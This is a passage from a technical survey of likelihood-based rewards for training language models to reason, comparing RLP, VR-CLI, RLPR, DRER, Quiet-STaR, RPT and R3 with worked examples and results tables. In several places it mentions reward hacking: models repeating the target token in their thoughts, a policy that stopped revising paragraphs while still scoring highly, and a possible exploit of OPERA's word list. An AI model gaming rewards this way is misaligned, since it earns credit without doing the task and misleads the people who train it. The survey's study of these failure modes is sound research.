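This is the simplest advantage-style reward, and it is positive exactly when the chain of thought makes the reference answer more probable. Dividing the raw log-probability by the answer's length is only a partial substitute, because stock phrases are easy to predict in an answer of any length.

### Reasoning Advantage

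Foster, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *On Reward Functions for Self-Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Supervised Datasets*, asked which reward suits a model that learns to reason during general pretraining. Methods such as STaR need questions with known answers. Foster and colleagues wanted to use unstructured pretraining text instead, so that developers could improve reasoning with more computation and without collecting labelled data.

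In a comparison of reward functions, the choice of function affected both what reasoning a model learned and where in a text it earned a reward for reasoning. The example above suggests that this is because raw likelihood would give the highest scores to the most predictable words in a document, whatever reasoning came before them.

Reasoning Advantage appears, from its name, to be an advantage-style reward. It helped a model improve its own reasoning on free-form question-answering data, where answers are unstructured and hard to verify.

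General text was harder. Foster and colleagues optimised the reward there with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from samples collected beforehand. They concluded that future work needs more powerful algorithms, possibly online ones that explore more of the reasoning chains a model could write. A reward can only be used to rank the chains that have been sampled, so a better formula makes little difference if hardly any of them help.

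### RLP: rewarding improvement on ordinary text

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, applied an advantage-style reward to pretraining text with an online algorithm. The model reads a document up to some position, writes a chain of thought, and then predicts the next token. Write $x_{<t}$ for the text so far and $x_t$ for the token that actually comes next. The reward is

$$r(z) = \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z) - \log \pi_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

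If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.2 without a chain of thought and 0.5 with one, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. The average reward over the tokens that could come next equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text.

The baseline comes from a second set of weights, $\phi$, which starts as a copy of the policy and follows it slowly. After each training step,

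$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this moving average as a compromise. They argue that the policy would drift too far from a frozen baseline, while a baseline that always matched the policy would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

For each position, the model writes 16 chains of up to 2,048 tokens. RLP computes a leave-one-out advantage for each chain and updates the model only through the chain's tokens. It treats the reward as a fixed number, so there is no imitation term. It also omits the ordinary next-token training loss. Every token in a document could be a target, but the experiments used one random token per document.

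The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of general pretraining data. For comparison, a second copy of the model continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. Both versions and the original model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by the same reinforcement learning with a verifier.

| Average accuracy | Starting model | Continued pretraining | RLP |
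|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 24.4% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| Science and general knowledge | 34.5% | 32.0% | 39.7% |
| Overall | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| Overall, after post-training | 39.3% | 39.9% | 42.5% |

In mathematics, RLP was only about one point ahead of continued pretraining. Most of its overall lead comes from science and general knowledge, where continued pretraining made the model worse. The science tests also count twice in the overall figure, once with the model's single most likely answers and once with sampled ones.

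Comparing RLP with continued pretraining on equal data favors RLP, because writing 16 chains per document takes much more computation than reading it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore also compared them at equal compute, training RLP on 170 million tokens and continued pretraining on 6 billion. On a slightly different set of tests, where the starting model averaged 34.2%, RLP reached 43.4% and continued pretraining 38.0%. Continued pretraining on only 170 million tokens had reached 35.0%, so the extra compute reduced RLP's lead from about eight points to about five.

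RLP also did better than RPT, an earlier method that rewards a chain only if the model then predicts the next token correctly. At equal compute, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. With equal input tokens, RLP led by a smaller margin, 43.4% to 41.7%, although RPT received rewards at many more positions.

The largest gain came from Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter model whose average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. After post-training, this 18.5-point lead shrank to 2.8 points. Much of the early gain was probably in skills that post-training also improves, such as putting answers in the format a test requires. For example, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 54.1% to 78.8%, while accuracy on the AMC23 mathematics competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2%.

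These tests show that training a model to predict ordinary text can teach it useful reasoning. But they all have short answers, so they don't show whether the same reward improves explanations or proofs.

### Why the baseline cancels

In RLP, the baseline has no effect on the update. All the chains in a group share the same text and the same next token, so they share the same baseline. Let $s_i$ be the log-probability of the next token after chain $i$, and $b$ the log-probability without a chain. The reward is $r_i = s_i - b$, and the group's average reward is $\bar r = \bar s - b$. RLP's advantage is then

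$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}(r_i - \bar r) = \frac{G}{G-1}\big((s_i - b) - (\bar s - b)\big) = \frac{G}{G-1}(s_i - \bar s)$$

The log-probability reward without a baseline would give the same result. For the two questions above, $G = 2$, so the factor in front is 2:

| Chain | Advantage from improvement | Advantage from raw log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, chain 1 | 2 × (−1 + 2) = +2 | 2 × (−3 + 4) = +2 |
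| A, chain 2 | 2 × (−3 + 2) = −2 | 2 × (−5 + 4) = −2 |
| B, chain 1 | 2 × (20 − 17.5) = +5 | 2 × (−40 + 42.5) = +5 |
| B, chain 2 | 2 × (15 − 17.5) = −5 | 2 × (−45 + 42.5) = −5 |

Training makes A's first chain more likely, even though that chain cuts the reference answer's probability by nearly two thirds. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't change this, because subtracting a constant leaves the standard deviation the same. Plain REINFORCE, which doesn't use groups, doesn't help either. It would give A's first chain a weight of −1, but the no-reasoning score is a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled chain, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update.

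Hatamizadeh and colleagues address part of this problem in an appendix. When every chain in a group does harm, training still favors the least harmful one. They argue that moving probability from very harmful chains to less harmful ones raises the expected reward, at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among the chains. In their example, four equally likely chains have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. One update raises the probability of the least harmful chain from 25% to 29.3% and the expected reward from −0.550 to −0.528.

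That argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the chains will become helpful. In the next two rounds of the example, the best chain's reward rises to −0.10 and then to +0.05, but these values are assumed, not derived from the update rule. RLP has no imitation term, so nothing in its objective directly makes the next token more probable after a given chain. Training may well produce better chains, but if it doesn't, the policy settles on the least harmful ones.

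The appendix does not mention that the baseline cancels. It credits the slow average with preventing inflated rewards, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tested four speeds for it:

| Share of the old baseline kept at each step | Overall average |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 38.8% |
| 0.995 | 39.2% |
| 0.999 | 39.5% |
| 0.9995 | 39.2% |

According to the equations in the RLP paper, all four settings produce the same advantages. The differences between their scores are therefore most likely random variation between runs, unless the code departs from the published algorithm, although the paper describes a clear peak at 0.999. If the differences are random, the spread of 0.7 points gives a rough idea of the noise, which is small next to RLP's lead of 5.3 points over continued pretraining at equal compute.

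RLP's results are therefore good evidence for the log-probability reward with a leave-one-out advantage and no imitation term, but not for the claim that subtracting a no-reasoning baseline improves training. The subtraction also gives little protection against training that makes the model worse. When the researchers limited chains to 64 tokens in another experiment, the overall average fell from 34.0% before training to 11.5%, although the reward still nominally measured improvement.

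### When the baseline does matter

The baseline affects training if the program uses it to compare chains from different questions. If a model were fine-tuned on the best two of the four chains in the first table, ranking by raw log-probability would select A's harmful chains, while ranking by improvement would select B's helpful ones. Offline filtering methods make this kind of selection.

Within a single question, the baseline matters only if the program does more than subtract it. Three methods do this in different ways.

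**A ratio with thresholds.** Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained Qwen 2.5 models to plan the next chapter of a novel. The policy reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about them and then writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model measures the perplexity of the real next chapter with and without this plan. The method, called VR-CLI, computes the percentage improvement:

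$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without it}}\right)$$

Because the baseline is now a divisor, subtraction no longer cancels it, and it determines how much each question counts. A one-point drop in perplexity is a 5% improvement if the baseline is 20 and a 20% improvement if it is 5. But this weighting also disappears if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, because every reward in the group has the same divisor.

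The thresholds keep the baseline relevant. VR-CLI gives a reward of 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for 1% to 2%, and 1 above that. If every plan makes the chapter less probable, they all score 0 and training reinforces none of them.

Even these small thresholds represent large changes in a chapter's probability, because chapters are long. For a chapter of 3,000 tokens, a 1% drop in perplexity makes the whole text about ten trillion times as probable. Large improvements were rare at first. Before training, the average improvement from the 7B model's plans was −0.06%, so on average the plans made chapters slightly harder to predict. Gurung and Lapata introduced the lower steps partly to reward promising plans at this stage.

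The dataset draws on 30 books published in or after 2024, with 1,004 chapters for training and 181 from four other books for testing. Human readers compared chapters in pairs and, on almost every criterion, preferred those written from the trained model's plans to those from the baselines, which included supervised fine-tuning. This is some of the most direct evidence that a likelihood reward can improve long free-form writing, because people judged the new chapters rather than their similarity to the originals. The preference was stronger for science fiction and fantasy, but four test books are too few to say much about genres.

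**Clipping at zero.** RLPR uses the average per-token probability of the reference answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, describe this score as the sum of an effect of the reasoning and an effect of everything else, including the question and the wording of the reference answer. To remove the second effect, they subtract the score without reasoning and then restrict the result to the range from 0 to 1:

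$$\hat r = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{avg}}^{\text{no reasoning}})\big)$$

Only the lower limit matters, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Without that limit, the baseline would cancel within the group. Yu and colleagues point out that dividing by the answer's length is redundant in GRPO, and the same reasoning applies to subtracting the baseline. With the limit, all harmful chains get a reward of 0. A helpful chain still gets a higher reward than the harmful ones in its group, but the model learns nothing from a group with only harmful chains.

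RLPR also skips questions whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, which follows the recent average standard deviation. Subtraction alone would not affect which questions it skips, but clipping does because it gives a group of harmful chains with quite different scores a standard deviation of zero.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics and tested it on seven sets of general and mathematical questions:

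| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| VeriFree | 49.4% |
| Model-based verifier | 52.0% |
| Rule-based verifier | 52.6% |
| RLPR | 53.6% |

RLPR also beat the rule-based verifier on Llama 3.1 8B, by 42.3% to 38.5%, and on Gemma 2 2B, by 26.0% to 25.3%. Yu and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline made training more stable. But RLPR also differs from VeriFree in its probability formula and filter, so the overall scores don't show how much the baseline contributed.

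**A bounded bonus.** He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, add an improvement score to an ordinary correctness reward. Their method, DRER, computes the difference $\Delta$ between the length-averaged log-probabilities with and without reasoning, and passes it through the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1:

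$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda \tanh(\Delta)$$

The task reward covers format and correctness and runs from −3 to 3, so at moderate values of $\lambda$ the bonus mainly separates chains that lead to equally good answers. The baseline has some influence because the curve is steep near zero and flattens further out, so a difference between two chains matters most when both are close to the no-reasoning score. Unlike clipping, the curve preserves the order of harmful chains, so the least harmful one can still rank first.

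DRER also shrinks the advantage of any response whose length falls outside the middle 90% of recent correct responses. In experiments by He and colleagues, a 7B Qwen model was trained for 400 steps on LogicTree, their own set of logic puzzles with true-or-false answers. Accuracy rose to about 60%, and responses used 75% fewer tokens than under the same algorithms without DRER. Some or all of that reduction may come from the length rule. DRER's main reward needs a verifier, so for free-form answers a designer would have to use the bonus alone or replace the verifier with a judge.

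The two example questions show how far these choices can diverge. Suppose that A's reference answer has 4 tokens, that B's has 100, and that the tokens within each answer are equally probable. The rewards would then be:

| Reward | A, chain 1 | A, chain 2 | B, chain 1 | B, chain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability improvement, as in RLP | −1 | −3 | +20 | +15 |
| VR-CLI, percentage | −28.4 | −111.7 | +18.1 | +13.9 |
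| VR-CLI, with thresholds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RLPR | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| DRER bonus | −0.24 | −0.64 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

The thresholded VR-CLI reward and RLPR both avoid reinforcing A's harmful chain. But VR-CLI's thresholds, which suit whole chapters, give both of B's chains the top score, so the model cannot learn which is better. Thresholds have to match the size of the improvements in the data. RLPR keeps the difference between B's chains. The DRER bonus reinforces A's less harmful chain. Unless the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the bonus reinforces that chain about eight times as strongly as B's better chain, because averaging over tokens shrinks improvements that are spread across a long answer.

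For free-form answers, a lower limit of zero is the simplest way to make the comparison with answering without reasoning affect training. The drawback is that early in training, when most reasoning chains may make the answer worse, the model gets no signal from many questions. A plain group advantage would at least steer it towards less harmful chains.

### Choosing the no-reasoning model

The choice of model for scoring answers without reasoning affects what the improvement means. VR-CLI uses the same frozen model for both scores, so any difference must come from the plan. It can also compute all the baselines once, before training starts. RLPR and DRER use the current policy for both scores. Their baseline stays up to date but needs recomputing, and it may fall if the policy becomes worse at answering directly, which would make the reasoning chains appear more helpful even if they hadn't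 changed.

RLP uses the current policy to score the token after a chain, but its baseline, the score without a chain, comes from a moving average of the policy's earlier weights. If the policy has become better at predicting this kind of text in general, even a useless chain can appear to help. Hatamizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a stale baseline makes gains artificially easy. After 200 steps, the length of several of their experiments, the moving average would still give about 82% of its weight to the starting model. This lag doesn't affect RLP's updates, because the baseline cancels out, but it would matter to anyone who used the improvement score to filter data or monitor training.

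A designer who lets the gradient flow through the reward faces a more serious problem. The gradient of the improvement has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta R_{\text{adv}} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x)$$

The first part is the imitation term. The second part trains the model to answer worse when it doesn't reason, which raises the measured improvement without making any reasoning chain better. RLP and RLPR avoid this by treating the reward as a fixed number, and VR-CLI avoids it by scoring with a frozen model.

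A baseline that has no effect on training can still be useful for measurement. *R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call software tools. Part of its reward is the success rate of a separate student model that continues from the policy's reasoning, minus the student's usual success rate on the same question. *R2IF* trains with GRPO, so this subtraction cancels too, but it also averages the difference over all test questions to measure whether the reasoning helps the student. For Llama 3.2 3B the average was 0.05, so the reasoning raised the student's success rate by five percentage points. The comparison methods had negative averages, so their reasoning lowered the student's success rate. A group advantage can't be used to tell whether the reasoning helps, because it averages zero in every group either way.

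An improvement is still weak evidence of good reasoning because, as with raw likelihood, a reasoning chain can raise the score by supplying the reference answer's wording or by giving the model more text to process. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the gain over a no-reasoning baseline with the gain from control texts that match the chain in length, form or tokens. If a scrambled version of a chain helps as much as the original, the improvement came from the chain's words rather than its argument.

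## Choosing where reasoning is rewarded

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) conjecture that extra thought makes little or no difference to how well a model predicts most chunks of online text. For example, a trained model can already predict the ending of "the person is run-", so thinking first is unlikely to help. Long reference answers have the same problem, because much of a paragraph about turbulence consists of grammar, linking words and terms repeated from the question.

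Rewarding reasoning in such places wastes computation, and it can also do harm if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, because this turns tiny accidental differences between chains into full-sized updates. A designer therefore must decide which questions or passages to train on, where in a passage the model should reason, how much of the following text to score, and how much weight to give each token of that text.

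### A thought after every token

Quiet-STaR made no selection at all. Training went through three steps:

1. After every token of a passage, the model writes a short chain, called a thought. It writes all the thoughts in parallel, and each pass through the model adds one token to every thought.
2. A small extra network looks at the model's state with and without the thought, and decides how far the thought should influence the prediction. Early in training, this keeps unhelpful thoughts from ruining the model's predictions.
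3. REINFORCE makes a thought more likely if it predicts the following text better than the other thoughts at the same position do.

If $p_j$ is the probability of the next few real tokens after thought $j$, and $\bar p$ is the average over the thoughts at that position, the reward is

$$r_j = \log p_j - \log \bar p$$

Zelikman and colleagues dropped negative rewards because training was more stable without them, though they acknowledge that this may introduce bias. They scored several tokens ahead so that a thought would depend less on the exact next word. Scoring more than one token added 0.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA. Scoring more than two brought no further gain.

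Training Mistral 7B on web pages with a lot of mathematics raised its accuracy from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without any training on the tests themselves. Training on more general web text raised accuracy to only 8.1% and 42.6%, which fits the idea that such text has fewer places where reasoning helps.

Averaged over all tokens, the thoughts hardly improved prediction. The gains were concentrated on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. But the model generated two 12-token thoughts at every position, which came to 6,144 tokens for a 256-token training passage. The extra network could ignore a useless thought only after the model had written it. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) reduces the computation needed to run the finished model by training it in stages, ending with ordinary next-token prediction without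 thoughts.

A short scoring window also makes a reward easy to earn by guessing. Some of the most helpful thoughts in Quiet-STaR were nearly continuations of the text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* that models tend to exploit this kind of reward by repeating the target token in the thought.

### Picking uncertain tokens in advance

Dong and colleagues' own method, RPT, selects positions before training starts. A small helper model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the text and computes the entropy of its 16 most likely next tokens:

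$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is close to zero when one token is nearly certain, and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. RPT discards low-entropy positions. At each remaining position, the policy writes eight chains, each ending in a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise.

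The policy was a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and the text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Dong and colleagues measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly at positions above three levels of entropy:

| Next-token accuracy | Entropy above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, without reasoning | 41.9% | 30.0% | 20.7% |
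| Policy before RPT, without reasoning | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Policy before RPT, with reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Policy after RPT, with reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Before training, the model could barely predict the next token when it reasoned first. This was probably partly because it misunderstood the task, since rewording the prompt raised initial accuracy from 3% to 6% in one test. After training, reasoning raised accuracy by three to four points, but each chain used up to 8,000 tokens to predict a single token.

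The benefit carried over to ordinary questions. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On a set of 200 questions with verifiable answers, the model scored 56.3%, against 51.2% before RPT. Further reinforcement learning with a verifier raised the scores to 58.3% with RPT and 52.7% without it, so RPT gave the model a higher starting score but didn't make the later training much more effective.

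None of this shows that picking uncertain tokens was better than picking tokens at random. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used one random token per document and got better results than RPT, but their reward also differed, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token choice either.

Entropy is an imperfect guide because it measures uncertainty, which reasoning can't always reduce. A model can work out what follows "17 × 24 =" by reasoning, but it can't work out the name that follows "my sister's name is", even though it may be very unsure what the name is.

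The opposite error, discarding a position where reasoning would help, is worse. Suppose that in a text, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. A weak helper might put 95% of its probability on the ball costing 10 cents, when the correct answer is 5 cents. Its entropy would be at most 0.33, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would discard the position as easy. The policy would then never train on the helper's confident mistakes, which are good places to teach reasoning.

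*LoopRPT* (2026) uses a teacher model to compute each token's entropy during training and keeps a fixed share of the tokens in each example, choosing the most uncertain. The selection can therefore change with the teacher's predictions, but tokens that the teacher gets wrong with confidence are still treated as easy. Both kinds of selection also ignore most of the text. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on a few selected tokens and ordinary next-token prediction on the rest, so the model still learns from the tokens that were not selected.

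### Scoring a sentence or a passage

A single token is a poor target for free-form reasoning, since a good argument can lead to many different next words. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025) uses whole sentences instead. Its method, RLPT, splits a document into sentences and discards very short ones. The policy reasons, then either predicts the next sentence or fills in a missing one from the text on both sides. A judge gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the real sentence, and 0 otherwise.

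At first the judge required the prediction to match exactly one sentence in meaning. This was too strict, because some sentences held a single formula and others the whole solution to a subproblem, and the policy often predicted several sentences' worth of material at once. Li and colleagues then showed the judge several of the following sentences and asked whether the prediction matched the beginning of that passage. Training became more stable, responses grew longer and mathematics scores improved. Using a language model to divide the text into single reasoning steps instead of sentences brought no clear improvement.

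For Qwen3-4B, the comparison was with the same model after a short round of supervised fine-tuning that prepared it for the task:

| Test | Before RLPT | After RLPT |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7% | 64.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 31.3% | 39.4% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 20.6% | 27.2% |
| AIME 2024, after further training with a verifier | 27.6% | 29.9% |

On AIME 2024, RLPT's lead shrinks from 6.6 points to 2.3 once both models train with a verifier, much as RLP's lead did. The training data for mathematics also included curated questions and answers, so not all of the gain came from reasoning about ordinary text.

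A judge can accept different wording, but it still accepts only one continuation. If a proof could proceed by induction or by contradiction, and the original uses induction, a correct sentence that starts a proof by contradiction scores 0. This is less of a problem when the task is to fill in a missing sentence, because the text after the gap often shows which approach the original used.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) scores longer continuations and doesn't require them to match the original. In its pretraining method, the policy continues a document for 128 tokens without writing a chain of thought first. A judge compares 16 continuations for quality, and in some runs also for safety or factual accuracy. The policy then learns to prefer the best continuation to the worst. In the safety runs, the candidates can also include the original text or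 a stronger model's rewrite of it.

After training for quality, a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model wrote continuations that beat the starting model's in 86.3% of comparisons. This figure overstates the gain, because training and evaluation used the same judge and prompt. The model's average score on standard tests, which don't depend on a judge, rose from 47.6% to 50.8%, while ordinary continued pretraining lowered it to 46.8%.

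Judging passages takes a lot of computing power, since comparing 16 continuations in pairs requires 120 judgments for every 128 tokens of text. When Tan and colleagues compared each continuation only with the original text, which takes 16 judgments, the win rate in their safety experiments fell from 73.6% to 59.6%. They accept that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining, and argue that computing power will keep growing while good text runs out.

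### Letting a teacher place the thoughts

Tan and colleagues also put chains of thought into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and training on questions. A larger teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, inserts thoughts into ordinary text where they seem useful, and the policy first learns to reproduce the text and the thoughts together. They then train the policy with reinforcement learning on other documents, for which the teacher chooses only the positions of the thoughts. At each position, the policy writes its own thought and continuation, and the teacher gives a reward of 1 if the continuation matches the original text well enough and 0 otherwise.

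All the versions of Llama-3-8B in this table finished with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics questions:

| Mid-training | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 16.5% |
| Text with the teacher's thoughts | 34.8% |
| The same, then rewarded thoughts | 38.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the teacher's thoughts, and rewarding the policy's own thoughts added less than four points. For Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model, the average of the five scores was 59.0% before any training on questions, fell to 42.9% after imitation, and recovered to 59.5% after reinforcement learning. Inserting thoughts therefore helped the weaker model, which could barely reason, but did almost nothing for Qwen3-8B, which could already reason.

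A teacher can find gaps in an argument that entropy-based selection misses because the next word is easy to guess. But the policy gets no reward for reasoning at positions the teacher misses. Using the same model as teacher and judge makes this worse, because a model that misses a gap when placing thoughts may also miss it when grading continuations.

### Giving more weight to the tokens that depend on reasoning

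When a question comes with a reference answer, the model reasons once and the designer chooses which of the answer's tokens count toward the reward. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) inspected reference answers from their datasets and found that typically only 2 to 3% of the tokens had probabilities that clearly varied with the model's chain of reasoning.

Suppose a 100-token reference answer has five tokens that depend on the reasoning. The argument in chain A is correct. The argument in chain B is wrong, but its style matches the reference answer, which makes each of the other 95 tokens slightly more probable.

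| Tokens | Probability after A | Probability after B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 that depend on the reasoning | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 80 that are easy to predict | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 15 others | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The average per-token probability is 0.835 after A and 0.843 after B, so the wrong chain gets the higher reward. Each of the five important tokens is 0.60 more probable after A, but this adds only 0.03 to A's average over 100 tokens. The other 95 tokens are each just 0.04 more probable after B, which adds 0.038 to B's average. With two chains, dividing by the standard deviation would turn B's lead of 0.008 into a full-strength update toward the wrong chain.

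The log-probability reward would rank A first, by 2.3. But a single formatting mark would reverse the ranking if its probability were 0.001 after B and 0.00001 after A. Xu and colleagues found that such tokens were the main reason log-probabilities did badly in their simulations.

Their reward, called R3, weights each token by how much its probability varies between chains:

$$R_{\text{R3}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,\operatorname{clip}(p_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_t}}{\sum_{k} e^{\omega\sigma_k}}$$

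Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the token's probability across the group of chains, and $\omega$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Clipping each probability to between roughly 0.05 and 0.85 removes small variations in the probabilities of tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible.

In the example, $\sigma_t$ is 0.30 for the five important tokens and 0.02 for the others. With $\omega = 2$, the highest value Xu and colleagues used, the five tokens' share of the weight rises from 5% to 8.4%.

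| Score | Chain A | Chain B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.835 | 0.843 | −0.008 |
| Weighted | 0.834 | 0.820 | +0.014 |
| Clipped | 0.795 | 0.771 | +0.024 |
| Weighted and clipped | 0.795 | 0.750 | +0.045 |

Clipping or weighting alone is enough to rank the right chain first, but clipping has the larger effect here. The weighting is mild because a probability's standard deviation cannot be much above 0.5, so at $\omega = 2$ no token gets more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. Values of $\omega$ above 4 concentrated the reward on too few tokens and amplified noise.

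The dilution gets worse as answers get longer. If one token carries the signal and the other tokens vary independently, the signal's share of a standardized advantage is inversely proportional to the square root of the answer's length, so going from 100 to 400 tokens halves it. If the other tokens rise and fall together, as they do when a reasoning chain imitates a style, the share is inversely proportional to the length, and the same increase cuts it to a quarter.

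Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three of their tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model on the financial questions. The first two columns below show win rates against the starting model, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. The contract score is F1, which accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, and the last column shows accuracy.

| Reward | Revising paragraphs | Medical questions | Reviewing contracts | Financial questions |
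|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 68.1 | 58.1% |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 49.5% | 48.0% | 73.6 | 66.4% |
| Average per-token probability | 54.3% | 52.3% | 78.2 | 66.8% |
| R3 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 80.6 | 67.1% |
| R3 with rubric checks | 61.6% | 56.1% | 80.8 | – |
| Full method, with question selection | 63.7% | 57.6% | 84.5 | 68.4% |

R3 beat the plain average by two to four points on the three tasks with long answers, but barely beat it on the financial questions, whose answers average six tokens. On the long-answer tasks, it also reached comparable results in a third to half of the training steps. These gains are on real free-form answers, although a judge measured two of them.

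R3 gives extra weight to tokens whose probability varies across chains, whatever the cause. If some chains use British spelling and others American, for example, the tokens affected by spelling get extra weight. Like other likelihood rewards, R3 can also reward text that isn't reasoning. When Xu and colleagues scored the reference answer after both the chain and the policy's own answer, the win rate on paragraph revision was 57.5%, practically the same as with the chain alone.

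Without further checks, the policy sometimes stopped revising paragraphs and still received high rewards. Rubric checks prevent this by discarding a group of answers if all its answers miss the same essential requirement, or if the highest-scoring ones miss too many essential requirements.

### Choosing questions by the effect of the chains

The variation between chains can also help select questions. Before training, Xu and colleagues sampled a group of chains for every question, took the 10% of reference tokens that varied most, and averaged their standard deviations. They kept the questions with the highest scores and a small extra share of hard ones. This left 18% of the paragraph-revision questions, 16% of the medical ones and 12.5% of the financial ones. Training on these sets worked better than training on all the questions, which could make the model collapse. RLPR also filters questions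 by how much the reward varies, but it averages over the whole answer, which can again hide the variation in the few important tokens.

This is a more direct test than entropy because it measures how the policy's own chains affect the reference answer. However, it cannot distinguish questions on which every chain fails in the same way from questions that need no reasoning, since the variation is close to zero in both cases. The filter therefore favors questions that the starting model can already partly solve.

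### Rewarding parts of the chain

Selection can also apply to the chain itself. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) updates the policy only through the 20% of chain tokens with the highest entropy, which tend to be where the reasoning could go in different directions. With a verifier, this matched or beat training on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 7.7 points on AIME 2024. Xu and colleagues combined this with R3, keeping 30 to 50% of the chain tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) treats the difference between tokens as a spectrum and adjusts their weights gradually, which avoids losing the tokens just below a hard cut-off.

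*OPERA* (2026) divides the chain of reasoning into steps and computes the log-probability of the reference answer after each one. A step earns a bonus if it makes the reference answer more probable and contains a word from a fixed list of words that signal self-correction. The size of the increase doesn't matter, and each successive bonus is smaller, which discourages padding. But a policy could learn to put a listed word in front of any step that would have helped anyway.

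### Dense or selective placement

The case for selective placement is mainly about cost. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences, and the policy writes eight chains of 1,000 tokens wherever it has to reason:

| Where the model reasons | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Before every token | 8,000,000 |
| Before the most uncertain 10% of tokens | 800,000 |
| Before every sentence | 320,000 |
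| Before one random token | 8,000 |

A helper model's single pass over the document takes almost no compute by comparison. If reasoning helps at 5% of positions, choosing positions at random finds a useful one once in 20 attempts on average. If the 10% of positions the helper ranks highest include all the useful ones, half the positions in that group are useful.

Selection has less effect on what the model learns than these figures suggest, as long as the algorithm doesn't divide group advantages by their standard deviation. Where no chain helps more than another, all the advantages are near zero and the position has little effect on the weights. The original form of GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which enlarges these small advantages, so a designer who uses it has a stronger reason to filter.

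Random placement covers everything, including the helper's confident mistakes. Designers can combine it with filtering by choosing most positions or questions with a filter and a small share at random. The random share also tests the filter. If chains improve the reference answer as often at random positions as at selected ones, the filter isn't finding the places where reasoning helps.

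## What likelihood rewards teach when answers are long

Choosing good places to reason helps only if the model keeps reasoning there. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that likelihood rewards work well on short answers but can train the model to stop reasoning on long ones.

The experiments used two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each trained separately on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain about 7,000 and 39,000 mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof contains about 50,000 theorems with proofs, and Alpaca contains about 50,000 general instructions, mostly with long responses. In the main runs, the policy generated 32 chains of thought for each short-answer question and four for each long-answer question. The likelihood rewards kept the imitation term.

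### Short answers: similar accuracy, different confidence

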